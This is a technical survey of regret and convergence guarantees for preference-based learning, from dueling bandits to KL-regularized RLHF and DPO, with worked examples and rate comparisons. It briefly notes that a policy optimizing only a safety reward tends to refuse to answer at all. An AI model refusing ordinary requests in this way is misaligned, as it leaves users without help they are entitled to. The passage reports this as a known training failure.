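# Regret and convergence guarantees for online learning from human preferences

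## What would a guarantee for online preference learning say?

In online preference learning, a system proposes answers, a person says which of two is better, a training step adjusts the system, and the updated system proposes new answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a text-prediction model into ChatGPT. Collecting human comparisons takes time and money, so it matters whether the answers will become good and how many comparisons that will take.

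Theorists study these questions in a simplified version of the loop, a type of bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), does not know which one pays best, and can find out only by playing. For a language model, each possible answer to a prompt corresponds to a machine. Instead of a payout, the learner sees only which of two answers a person preferred.

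Under a typical guarantee, the learner's total shortfall over T rounds stays below an explicit bound with probability at least 95%, provided that people choose according to a certain rule and the learner considers a rich enough set of explanations for their choices. Two theorems that sound alike can guarantee quite different things if they define shortfall differently or make different assumptions about people.

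### One round of the loop

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each answer to a prompt. Here the policy is the language model itself. The *reference policy*, written π₀, is the model as it stands when preference training begins, usually after a round of training on example answers that people wrote. One round t then goes like this:

1. A prompt x arrives at random from a fixed distribution of prompts.
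2. The learner samples two answers, at least one of them from its current policy π_t.
3. A person compares the two and picks one. This single bit is all the feedback there is.
4. The learner adds the comparison to all earlier ones and refits its estimate of what people like.
5. The new estimate determines a new policy, and the next round begins.

Algorithms differ in where the second answer comes from. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard online protocol, in which both answers come from the current policy. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the second answer comes from the reference policy instead, so each new answer is compared with one from the same fixed policy.

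In offline training, developers instead collect the comparisons once, typically between answers from the reference policy, and fit everything to that fixed set. Most RLHF implementations work this way, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025). If the reference policy almost never gives some excellent answer, the data contain almost no comparisons involving that answer, and better fitting can't make up for the missing data. The teams behind Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 took an intermediate approach, giving paid raters new models to evaluate about once a week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023). In a theorem, each such week counts as one round with a large batch of comparisons.

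### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, the learner needs an assumption about how people make them. Nearly all of this literature starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

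The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Take a single prompt with three possible answers whose hidden rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A person who follows the model picks the best answer over the worst 73% of the time, and the best over the middle one 62% of the time. So the choices are noisy even when one answer is clearly better. They also carry no information about the absolute level of the rewards, since adding the same constant to all three changes no probability. (Real choices can break the rule, for example by running in a circle, and some theorems use weaker models of choice for that reason.)

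Given a pile of comparisons, the learner looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. This is a *maximum-likelihood* fit. It maximizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the person picked and y⁻ the other one. The fitted function is the *reward model*. Suppose people compare the first two of our three answers 100 times and the better one wins 62 times. The fit then puts the difference in reward at log(62/38), or 0.49, very close to the truth. But the standard error is about 0.2, so the same data are compatible with a difference anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. To cut that error to a tenth, one needs a hundred times as many comparisons. This slow shrinkage of statistical error lies behind most of the rates below.

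### The objective and its solution

One might expect the learner to seek the policy with the highest expected reward. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = (expected reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over answers that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty; many papers write η for its inverse, 1/β. Xiong and colleagues describe two problems with maximizing reward without this penalty. The best policy always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so variety is lost, and it exploits any mistakes in the fitted reward. For instance, a policy that only maximizes a "safety reward" tends to refuse to answer at all.

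The penalty has a mathematical benefit too, because the best policy now has an explicit formula. For any reward function r,

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts with its reference probability and gains weight exponentially with its reward. To see why this is optimal, substitute the formula into the objective. For a single prompt, a line of algebra gives

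J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive. The best choice is therefore π = π_r, which attains the maximum value, β log Z(x). Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) start their analysis from both facts in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*.

Back to the three answers, with a reference policy that gives each of them probability one third and β = 0.5. The exponential weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, and dividing by their sum gives the optimal policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Here is how it compares with three other policies:

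| Policy | Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | KL from reference | J(π) | Shortfall from the best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.154 |
| Always the best answer | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 1.099 | 0.451 | 0.204 |
| Optimal for a wrong estimate (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0.450, 0.450, 0.100 | 0.675 | 0.149 | 0.600 | 0.054 |
| Optimal | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.788 | 0.266 | 0.654 | 0 |

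In the second row, a policy that always gives the best answer does worse under this objective than one that has learned nothing, because the penalty for moving away from the reference outweighs the gain from better answers. The third row shows a learner partway through training. It has learned that the last answer is bad but cannot yet tell the first two apart, which lowers its objective value by 0.054.

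At β = 0.5 the penalty is heavy. Li and Yan cite an optimal value of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. With β = 0.02, the middle answer in the example has a probability of about one in seventy billion. The policy is then practically deterministic, and the penalty barely affects the reward the policy earns.

The formula for π_r also works in reverse, and a popular training method rests on this. Solving for the reward gives

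r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward Z(x) cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, could therefore put the expression straight into the likelihood and fit the policy itself. Training maximizes the sum of

log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))

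over the weights of the language model. There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning stage. This is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. Online DPO runs the same fit again and again while it collects new comparisons from the current policy.

### Four things a theorem can bound

The basic quantity, shown in the last column of the table, is the *suboptimality gap* of a policy π. It equals J(π⋆) − J(π), where π⋆ is the best policy for the true reward, and it describes one policy at one moment. A policy with a gap of at most ε is *ε-optimal*.

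*Regret* adds up the gaps over the whole course of learning:

Reg(T) = gap of π₁ + gap of π₂ + … + gap of π_T.

Regret measures the total performance lost during learning. In our example, a learner that never improved on the reference policy would have a regret of 0.154 · T, which grows linearly with T. A theorem is interesting if it shows slower than linear growth, since the average gap per round must then fall towards zero.

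This definition of regret counts only one of the two answers in each pair. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the other answer always comes from the reference policy. Counting its gap would add 0.154 per round in the example, so regret would grow linearly however well the learner did. Xiong and colleagues deliberately use the freedom this gives them. They call the policy that counts the "main agent" and its partner the "enhancer", and the enhancer may give poor answers as long as they make for informative comparisons. A regret bound of this kind therefore covers the quality of the learned policies, but not the quality of the answers people had to read during learning.

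Another choice is the objective. *Regularized regret* uses J, which includes the penalty, while ordinary regret uses reward alone. At β = 0.5, the optimal regularized policy has an expected reward of 0.788 out of a possible 1, so over 10,000 rounds its ordinary regret is about 2,100 and its regularized regret is zero. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) adds a mixed case, which compares the learner with the best regularized policy but counts only the unregularized cost. One can convert a regularized guarantee into an ordinary one if β is small. In the example, the ordinary gap is at most the regularized gap plus β log 3, and this added term is 0.55 at β = 0.5 but only 0.011 at β = 0.01. However, many bounds get much worse as β shrinks.

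*Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons that suffice to learn an ε-optimal policy. It is the natural measure for offline training, which has no rounds over which to sum regret, and for a developer who cares about the finished model rather than how well it performs during training.

*Convergence of an optimizer* means that a training method, such as gradient descent on a neural network, finds the best fit to the data. The definitions so far are statistical and concern how much the learner can infer from the data if it can compute that fit. Most regret theorems set aside whether it can. Xiong and colleagues explicitly assume a "policy improvement oracle" that returns the exact optimal policy for any reward function. Xie and colleagues prove their result for the exact minimizer of a training loss, and they note that this loss is generally non-convex, so a descent method can get stuck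 short of the minimum. An optimization theorem might show that training reaches the best fit to a given set of comparisons, but not whether those comparisons were the right ones to collect.

### From regret to a single policy

Developers release one model, but a regret bound covers a sequence of T policies, so they need to derive a guarantee for a single policy. The average gap is Reg(T)/T, and the best policy's gap is no larger than that. If regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, at least one of the policies is 0.01-optimal, but the bound doesn't identify which one. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues returns the policy with the highest J among all rounds, and they suggest estimating J on validation data. Developers can also pick a round at random and use its policy, in which case the expected gap equals the average.

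Low total regret does not imply that the *last* policy is good. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds would allow 9,900 perfect rounds followed by 100 disastrous ones with a gap of 1 each. Some proofs also cover the last policy because they bound the gap in every round separately. In the basic case that Wang and colleagues treat, where the learner observes numerical rewards, the gap in round t is at most of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

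Two growth rates come up again and again, √T and log T. With all constants set to one, they look like this:

| Rounds T | Regret √T | Average gap | Regret log T | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 13.8 | 0.00001 |

A regret of √T gives an average gap of 1/√T, so a gap of ε takes 1/ε² rounds, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01 and a million for ε = 0.001. With logarithmic regret, about 650 rounds are enough for an average gap of 0.01, and about 9,100 for 0.001. Offline theorems have the same contrast, between 1/ε² and 1/ε samples. Wu and colleagues recall that, for ordinary reward, √T and 1/ε² are long-standing lower limits that no algorithm can beat on every problem. The faster rates hold for the regularized objective, whose penalty makes the loss from a small error in the reward proportional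 to the square of that error.

### The conditions attached

Here is a complete example of an online guarantee. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that fits a reward by maximum likelihood, plays the policy π_r for the fitted reward, and compares each answer with one from the reference policy. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its regularized regret is

O((1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ)).

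The O means "at most a constant times". Every symbol inside it stands for a condition or a price.

N is the size of the *model class*, the set of reward functions among which the learner chooses. The theorem assumes *realizability*, which means that the true reward is one of the N. Xie and colleagues, who fit policies directly, assume instead that the best policy is in their class. For a language model, the class would be everything that one architecture can express with different weights. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly with the size of the class. Going from a thousand candidate functions to a million adds 6.9 to log N. Infinite classes need a finer measure of size but follow the same pattern. Many online bounds also contain a factor called the *eluder dimension*, which measures how long a learner that has fitted all past data can keep mispredicting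 new data. Wang and colleagues replaced it with log T.

The *failure probability* δ covers bad luck, such as unrepresentative prompts, unlucky samples, or people who happen to choose against their own preferences many times in a row. It also appears inside a logarithm, so lowering it from 5% to 0.05% adds only 4.6 to the same sum. But whatever the value of δ, the theorem gives no guarantee if its assumptions fail, either because people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes or because the true reward is outside the class.

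*Coverage* describes whether the data contain the answers that matter. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the three-answer example it is 0.665/0.333, or about 2. Wu and colleagues show that the ratio cannot exceed e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound is a harmless 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 5 · 10²¹ at β = 0.02. The factor e^(2/β) in the theorem above comes from a similar ratio between the policies that gathered the data and the policies on which the fit has to be accurate.

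In offline theorems, coverage appears by name. For the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues guarantee an ε-optimal policy from

m ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C compares the reference policy with the answers in the data set. If both answers in every pair follow the reference policy's own probabilities, C is 1. If the data lack some answer that the reference policy can give, C is infinite and the guarantee is void. With C = 1, β = 0.5, a thousand candidate functions and δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.05 takes about 350,000 comparisons. With β = 0.02 and everything else the same, the formula asks for more than 10⁴⁸.

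Finally, the O notation omits the constants. Wang and colleagues give theirs for numerical rewards, where the bound has the same form and the leading constant is 72. At β = 0.5, with the same thousand functions and the same δ, the bound on regret over 10,000 rounds is about 3 million. Since the gap at this β cannot exceed 1 in any round, regret over those rounds cannot exceed 10,000. The bound falls below this maximum of 1 per round only after nearly eight million rounds. Proofs of this kind usually use larger constants than necessary, so these figures do not predict how many comparisons a real system needs. The theorem establishes how regret grows with T, N and δ once T is large, but it may well give no useful limit for a training run of a given length.

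## What was proved for dueling bandits and small decision problems?

Much of the theory of learning from comparisons goes back to a problem about search engines. A company installing a search system for a new customer wants to find out which of the system's K ranking functions works best there. Users can't put a number on the quality of a page of results, but if the page mixes results from two ranking functions, their clicks reveal which one they prefer. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) turned this into a mathematical problem with no prompts, reference policy or KL penalty. It therefore isolates what a learner can achieve from comparisons alone.

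### Duels between a few arms

Each ranking function is an *arm* of this bandit. In every round the learner picks two arms, possibly the same one twice, and sees which one wins. Arm i beats arm j with probability 1/2 + ε_ij, and this probability stays fixed over time. Yue and colleagues assume that the arms have an order from best to worst, in which the better of two arms wins more often than it loses. For any three arms i, j and k, listed from better to worse, they also require two properties:

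- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: ε_ik ≥ max(ε_ij, ε_jk). The best of the three has at least as large an advantage over the worst as either neighbouring pair shows.
- The *stochastic triangle inequality*: ε_ik ≤ ε_ij + ε_jk. That advantage is no larger than the two smaller ones added together.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. For the three answers with hidden rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, each answer has an advantage of 0.122 over the next one down. The best has an advantage of 0.231 over the worst, which is larger than either of those two advantages and slightly smaller than their sum.

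Regret here counts lost winning probability instead of lost reward. In each round, the learner pays the best arm's advantage over the first arm shown plus its advantage over the second. Yue and colleagues keep this sum low with an algorithm called Interleaved Filter, which works as follows if the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance:

1. Pick an arm at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining arm in turn, over and over, and record the share of duels it wins against each. After t duels with an arm, the true winning probability very likely lies within √(log(TK²)/t) of that share.
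3. Drop any arm for which this whole interval lies above one half, since the candidate is then almost certainly better.
4. If the whole interval for some arm lies below one half, that arm becomes the new candidate. Drop the old candidate and every arm that was losing to it, even narrowly, and restart the counts.
5. Once a single arm is left, show it against itself for the rest of the rounds.

If the first candidate is the best of the same three answers and T = 10,000, the interval typically excludes one half after about 210 duels with the worst answer and about 760 with the middle one. These duels add roughly 49 and 93 to the regret, which then stays at about 142 for the remaining 9,000 rounds.

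The middle answer costs more in total, although each duel with it costs less. Telling apart two arms that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels, and each duel costs about ε, so the total is about 1/ε. Added up over the arms, this gives an expected regret of

O((K/ε) · log T),

where ε is the best arm's advantage over the runner-up. Without the extra pruning in step 4, the bound has K log K in place of K. Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on (K/ε) log T by more than a constant factor on all problems of this kind. Later work could therefore only improve the constant or change the problem. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, did both. They cut the constant by almost half compared with earlier results, and they let the learner compare more than two arms at once, which tightens their bound further.

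The logarithm in this bound depends on a clear gap between the best arm and the rest. If ε is tiny, K/ε is huge, but mistaking one arm for the other then costs very little. Over T rounds the regret can't exceed about 2εT if every inferior arm is behind by ε. The hardest case lies where the two limits meet, at an ε of about √(K log T / T), and there the regret is about √(K·T·log T). So a bound that has to hold for every possible gap grows like √T, and most of the bounds below have this form. (The logarithmic rates for the regularized objective have another source, the KL penalty, and don't need a gap between the best answer and the runner-up.)

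### Why both arms count

In the search problem, users see results from both ranking functions, so a bad one harms them whether it is listed first or second. Yue and colleagues call the sum over both arms *strong regret*, and they also define *weak regret*, which counts only the better of the two. A learner that always showed the best answer next to the worst one would have no weak regret, but its strong regret would grow by 0.231 per round, reaching 2,310 after 10,000 rounds.

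Counting regret for both arms also creates a problem that ordinary bandits don't have. Playing the best arm in an ordinary bandit still gives information about its payout, but comparing the best arm with itself gives none, because each copy is equally likely to win. The only action with no regret is therefore uninformative, and the learner has to decide when to stop comparing different arms. Interleaved Filter achieves the same bound for both kinds of regret, up to a constant, and the proof for strong regret uses the triangle inequality.

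The dilemma also rules out some algorithms that would be efficient at finding the best arm. In a knockout tournament, three bad arms that are almost equally bad might meet early. If they differ by γ, the tournament takes about 1/γ² duels to rank them, and each duel shows users two bad arms. Interleaved Filter avoids this by always comparing arms with the current candidate. It drops a bad arm as soon as the candidate has clearly beaten it, without ranking the bad arms among themselves.

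The ordering assumption guarantees a *Condorcet winner*, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. Without this assumption, there may be no such arm. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, then every arm loses to some other arm. One substitute is the *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of arms that wins at least half of its duels against any single arm. Here, choosing A, B or C with equal probability wins exactly half of the duels against each arm.

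### From arms to trajectories

A robot or a game-playing program makes a series of decisions before anyone judges the outcome. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. At each of H steps, the learner is in one of S states and takes one of A actions, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. H is the *horizon*, and one complete run is a *trajectory*. A policy now gives an action for every state. Text generation fits this model too, with the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that people find it hard to rate each fragment separately, so asking them to compare two finished texts is more realistic.

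Interleaved Filter's regret bound is proportional to the number of arms, so it is too large to be useful if every policy is treated as an arm. Ten states, two actions and ten steps already allow 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. A useful algorithm has to apply what it learns about one policy to others. This is difficult because it can't tell from one bit about two whole trajectories which of the decisions in them were good or bad.

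Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee in this setting. They assume that each state-action pair has a hidden reward, that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of these, and that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 1/2 plus a multiple of the difference in their total rewards. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and dynamics. In each round it draws two models from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and receives a preference between the two resulting trajectories. The two draws differ a lot while the distribution is wide, which makes the comparison informative, and both policies converge to the best one as the distribution narrows.

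The regret, summed over both policies, grows at the rate S·√(2AT log A), where T counts single steps rather than rounds. The proof bounds the ratio between the squared loss in a round and the information the round yields about the best policy. For one of the two policies, this ratio is at most SA/2 in the limit. The total information a learner can gain is at most the logarithm of the number of policies, so the total loss is also bounded. The result is an average over the learner's prior beliefs, so it doesn't cover every individual problem, and it is asymptotic, so it is unknown when the rate sets in. In simulations with at most 100 states and preferences generated by a formula, the method clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm and came close to one that observed the true rewards.

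### Winning more often is not the same as earning more

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave bounds for a finite number of comparisons. They first had to deal with a problem that doesn't arise with fixed arms, which is that a policy with a higher average reward can lose most of its comparisons. Suppose policy 1 earns a reward of 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, while policy 2 always earns 0.01. Policy 1 earns ten times as much on average, but if people always pick the trajectory with the higher reward, it loses 90% of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues show that such preferences between policies can even form a cycle, although every trajectory has a well-defined reward.

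Noise in people's choices can help here, because it makes the probability of a choice depend on the size of the difference in reward. With the Bradley–Terry sigmoid, people would choose almost at random between rewards of 0 and 0.01 but prefer 1 to 0.01 about 73% of the time, so policy 1 would win about 52% of comparisons. If people were much more sensitive to small differences, for example if all rewards were multiplied by 100 before applying the sigmoid, policy 1 would win only about 34%. Xu and colleagues therefore assume directly that the better of two policies has an advantage at least proportional to its lead in expected reward. Under this assumption, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the Condorcet winner.

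With a simulator that can start from any state, their algorithm works backwards. At every state of the last step, it runs a dueling bandit among the A available actions. It then moves back one step and compares actions again, following each with the best continuation found so far. With a suitable dueling-bandit method, this yields an ε-optimal policy after

O((H²·S·A / ε²) · log(S/δ))

comparisons. With 20 states, two actions, five steps and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 100,000. The known lower limit, SA/ε², would be 4,000 in this case, so there may be room for improvement by a factor of H².

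Without a simulator, the learner has to reach each state before it can compare actions there. Xu and colleagues therefore give the learner an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state. The number of comparisons stays the same, but the number of steps in the environment grows like 1/ε³ in one version. Another version reduces this to 1/ε² but needs more comparisons. All of these results concern the final policy and don't limit how bad the trajectories people have to watch during learning can be.

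### Larger classes and the eluder dimension

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful when there are many states. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) began to address this by describing each trajectory with d known features. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives the resulting regret as κ·d·√T up to logarithmic factors, where κ grows as the sigmoid flattens. The environment still had to have few states.

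Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) removed this limit in *Human-in-the-loop*. They allow any class of functions for people's preferences and any class of models for the dynamics, and they measure the difficulty of each class by its eluder dimension.

Let F be a class of functions and α a tolerance. A new case x is *α-independent* of earlier cases x₁, …, x_n if F contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on the earlier cases,

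√( Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ) ≤ α,

but differ by at least α on x. The data then don't settle what happens at x. The α-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every case is independent of all those before it, for some common tolerance of α or more.

For example, suppose an answer has two features, such as accuracy and clarity, and its score is w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. The learner has seen one answer with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). If it knew both scores exactly, it would know both weights, and no other answer could surprise it. But suppose it knows the scores only to a tolerance of 0.1. Two candidate functions may then differ by 0.07 on each of these answers, and so by 0.14 on an answer with features (1, 1). This exceeds 0.1, so the third answer can still surprise the learner. Once the learner has seen that answer too, two functions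 that fit all three can differ on it by at most 0.08, which is within the tolerance, so it can no longer surprise the learner.

In general, linear functions of d features have an eluder dimension of order d·log(1/α), regardless of the number of answers. Generalized linear models, such as the sigmoid of a linear score, behave similarly. At the other extreme, a table with a separate, unrelated score for each of N answers has an eluder dimension of at least N, because the learner can't infer an unseen answer's score from the others.

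The algorithm of Chen and colleagues keeps every preference function and every model of the dynamics that fits the data well enough. From these it works out which policies could still be the best. Among those, it runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. This limits regret because any policy that could still be the best can fall short only by as much as the learner is uncertain, and the eluder dimension bounds how much uncertainty can accumulate over all rounds. For linear classes with d_M features for the dynamics and d_P for the preferences, the regret over T rounds is

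d_M·√(H·T) + d_P·√T

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than (d_M + d_P)·√T on all such problems, so only a factor of √H remains open. As with Yue and colleagues, this regret counts lost winning probability for both policies, and the theorem assumes that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. It does not assume that a hidden reward exists.

### Turning preferences into rewards

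Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed that preference learning often doesn't need its own algorithms, because it can use the ones researchers had spent decades developing for numerical rewards. Their reduction translates people's preferences into rewards that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from.

Fix one trajectory τ₀ as a yardstick. Whenever the algorithm wants to know the reward of a trajectory τ, people compare τ with τ₀. If τ wins with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model gives

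r(τ) − r(τ₀) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The translator returns this number as the reward. Subtracting the same constant r(τ₀) from every trajectory's reward doesn't change which policy is best. But the translator needs many comparisons. For a trajectory that wins 62% of the time, it takes about 1,700 comparisons to bring the standard error of the returned reward down to 0.05. To avoid repeating this for each new trajectory, the translator fits a reward function to all answers so far and requests comparisons only for trajectories where the fit is still uncertain. For rewards that are linear in d features, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give the number of comparisons as κ²d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

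This method requires people's choices to come from a hidden reward through a known, invertible function. If preferences are circular, no consistent reward exists to pass to the reward-based algorithm. That algorithm must also tolerate small errors in the rewards it receives, and the whole procedure is only as fast as the algorithm. The guarantee covers the final policy, not regret, because every comparison includes the same fixed reference.

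Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound with a reduction in the opposite direction. Suppose each trajectory either succeeds or fails. One can turn two such outcomes into a preference by choosing the successful trajectory and tossing a coin to break ties. Any algorithm for preferences can therefore solve the success-or-failure problem, so the known lower bounds for that problem also apply to preference learning.

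### Exploring by adding noise

The methods of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee and of Chen and colleagues have good rates, but they require a search over sets of policies that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently, even with few states. Wu and Sun replaced this search with random noise. Their main algorithm covers *linear* decision processes, in which d known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. In each round it does the following:

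1. Fit the reward to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Add random noise to the fitted reward and to the estimated long-term value of each action, with more noise where the data are thin.
3. Compute the best policy for these noisy estimates, step by step from the end of the trajectory.
4. Run this policy and the one from the previous round, and ask people to compare the two trajectories only if the learner is uncertain enough about the outcome.

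The noise occasionally makes an untested action look attractive, and so the learner tries it. Comparing with the previous policy, not with a fixed one, means that both trajectories improve over time, so regret for both can stay low. If the learner asks often enough, the regret is

√T · d³ · H^(5/2) · γ + d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) · γ³

up to logarithmic factors, where γ depends on κ and on the size of the reward weights. According to Wu and Sun, this was the first algorithm with sublinear worst-case regret from preferences that also runs in polynomial time. But polynomial does not mean small. With d = H = 10, and with γ and all constants set to one, the second term is 10¹⁴. A learner that never improved would lose at most 20 per round, so the bound carries no information for the first five trillion rounds.

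Wu and Sun also showed that a learner can make fewer comparisons if it accepts more regret. For instance, it needs only about √T comparisons to achieve regret of order T^(3/4), and earlier lower bounds imply that this tradeoff is the best possible in T. For nonlinear classes, they analyzed a second algorithm, which samples complete models much as Novoseller and colleagues do. They proved a finite-time bound for it that depends on a smaller variant of the eluder dimension, but this bound again holds only on average over the learner's prior.

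The 2025 algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keeps the noise on the reward and uses an existing reinforcement-learning method for the rest. They assume an *oracle*, a subroutine that returns a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. With this oracle, the regret is of order √(κ·d³·T) up to logarithmic factors, which lowers the dependence on dimension from d³ to d^(3/2). A variant explores more aggressively by ignoring the current estimate when it draws the noisy reward. Its regret may grow linearly during training, but it returns a final policy with a gap of about √(κ·d³/T).

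They also refined the algorithm, because people can't answer a question after every run. The refined version collects many pairs of trajectories before requesting any preferences, and it updates its estimate only when the new data would add substantial information. With ten features, an effective horizon of ten steps and a rule that waits until a certain measure of information doubles, 10,000 rounds need at most about 160 batches. Within each batch, a method from experimental design picks the pairs that are most informative about the reward weights. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the task's own reward, this version performed as well as training on the true reward and needed far fewer answers than the basic algorithm.

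### The rates side by side

The table omits constants, and all rows after the first two also omit logarithmic factors. The figures for Pacchiano, Saha and Lee and for Wang, Liu and Jin are the ones Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report.

| Work | Setting | What the rate bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 2009 | K ordered arms | Regret in winning probability | (K/ε)·log T |
| Novoseller and colleagues, 2019 | S states, A actions, linear preference curve | Average regret in reward, asymptotic, T in steps | S·√(2AT log A) |
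| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | S states, A actions | Comparisons for an ε-optimal policy | H²SA/ε² |
| Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021 | Few states, d trajectory features | Regret in reward | κd√T |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | General classes; rate for linear ones | Regret in winning probability | d_M√(HT) + d_P√T |
| Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023 | Linear reward, reward-based algorithm as subroutine | Comparisons for an ε-optimal policy | κ²d³/ε² |
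| Wu and Sun, 2023 | Linear rewards and dynamics | Regret in reward | √T·d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2025 | Linear reward, oracle for planning | Regret in reward | √(κd³T) |

The formulas alone aren't enough to rank the rows, because regret in winning probability is at most 1 per round, while regret in reward can grow with the horizon H. A bound with no explicit H may still depend on the horizon through κ. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, κ for the sigmoid is about e^H, or 22,000 for ten steps.

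### What stands in the way for language models

The approach of Yue and colleagues requires few enough arms to try each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 fragments, which is too many to try. Bounds that depend on the number of states have the same problem, since every possible beginning of a text is a separate state.

Linear features avoid the counting, but the theorems require the features to be fixed and known in advance. A language model learns its features and changes them during training. One could freeze them and learn only a linear reward on top. With 4,096 frozen features, a common size for a model's internal representation, and with κ and the constants set to one, the bound √(d³T) falls below T only after about 69 billion comparisons. A general function class would allow the features to change, but one would have to bound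 its eluder dimension, and the convenient bounds are for linear and closely related functions.

The remaining obstacle is planning. Language models are easier than robots in one respect, because each chosen fragment is just added to the text, so the dynamics are trivial. But nearly all of these algorithms compute a best policy for the estimated reward in every round, either by working backwards through the states or by calling an oracle. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that their oracle assumption holds for problems with few states and for linear decision processes. In their experiment they used 30 steps of *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method for training a neural network that limits the size of each update. This worked well for the pole on the cart, but their theorem applies only if those 30 steps return a nearly optimal policy.

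## Why can a penalty for leaving the starting model speed up learning?

The first guarantees for preference learning with a KL penalty had no better rate than those for reward alone. The guarantees of Xiong and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues both required on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to find an ε-optimal policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to proof techniques carried over from problems without a penalty. They point out that developers often get large improvements from only tens of thousands of samples, which the earlier rates do not explain.

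A faster rate for this bandit problem first appeared in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). With N candidate reward functions, the number of samples it requires is of order

max(D²/β², 1/(β·ε)) · log N,

where D measures how well the reference policy covers the possible answers. For small ε this grows like 1/ε, and the same work contains a matching lower bound. But D can be enormous, and the result concerns a two-stage sampling plan instead of regret. A few months later, Zhao and colleagues removed D and proved the first logarithmic regret bound for the online problem.

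### The cost of an error is its square

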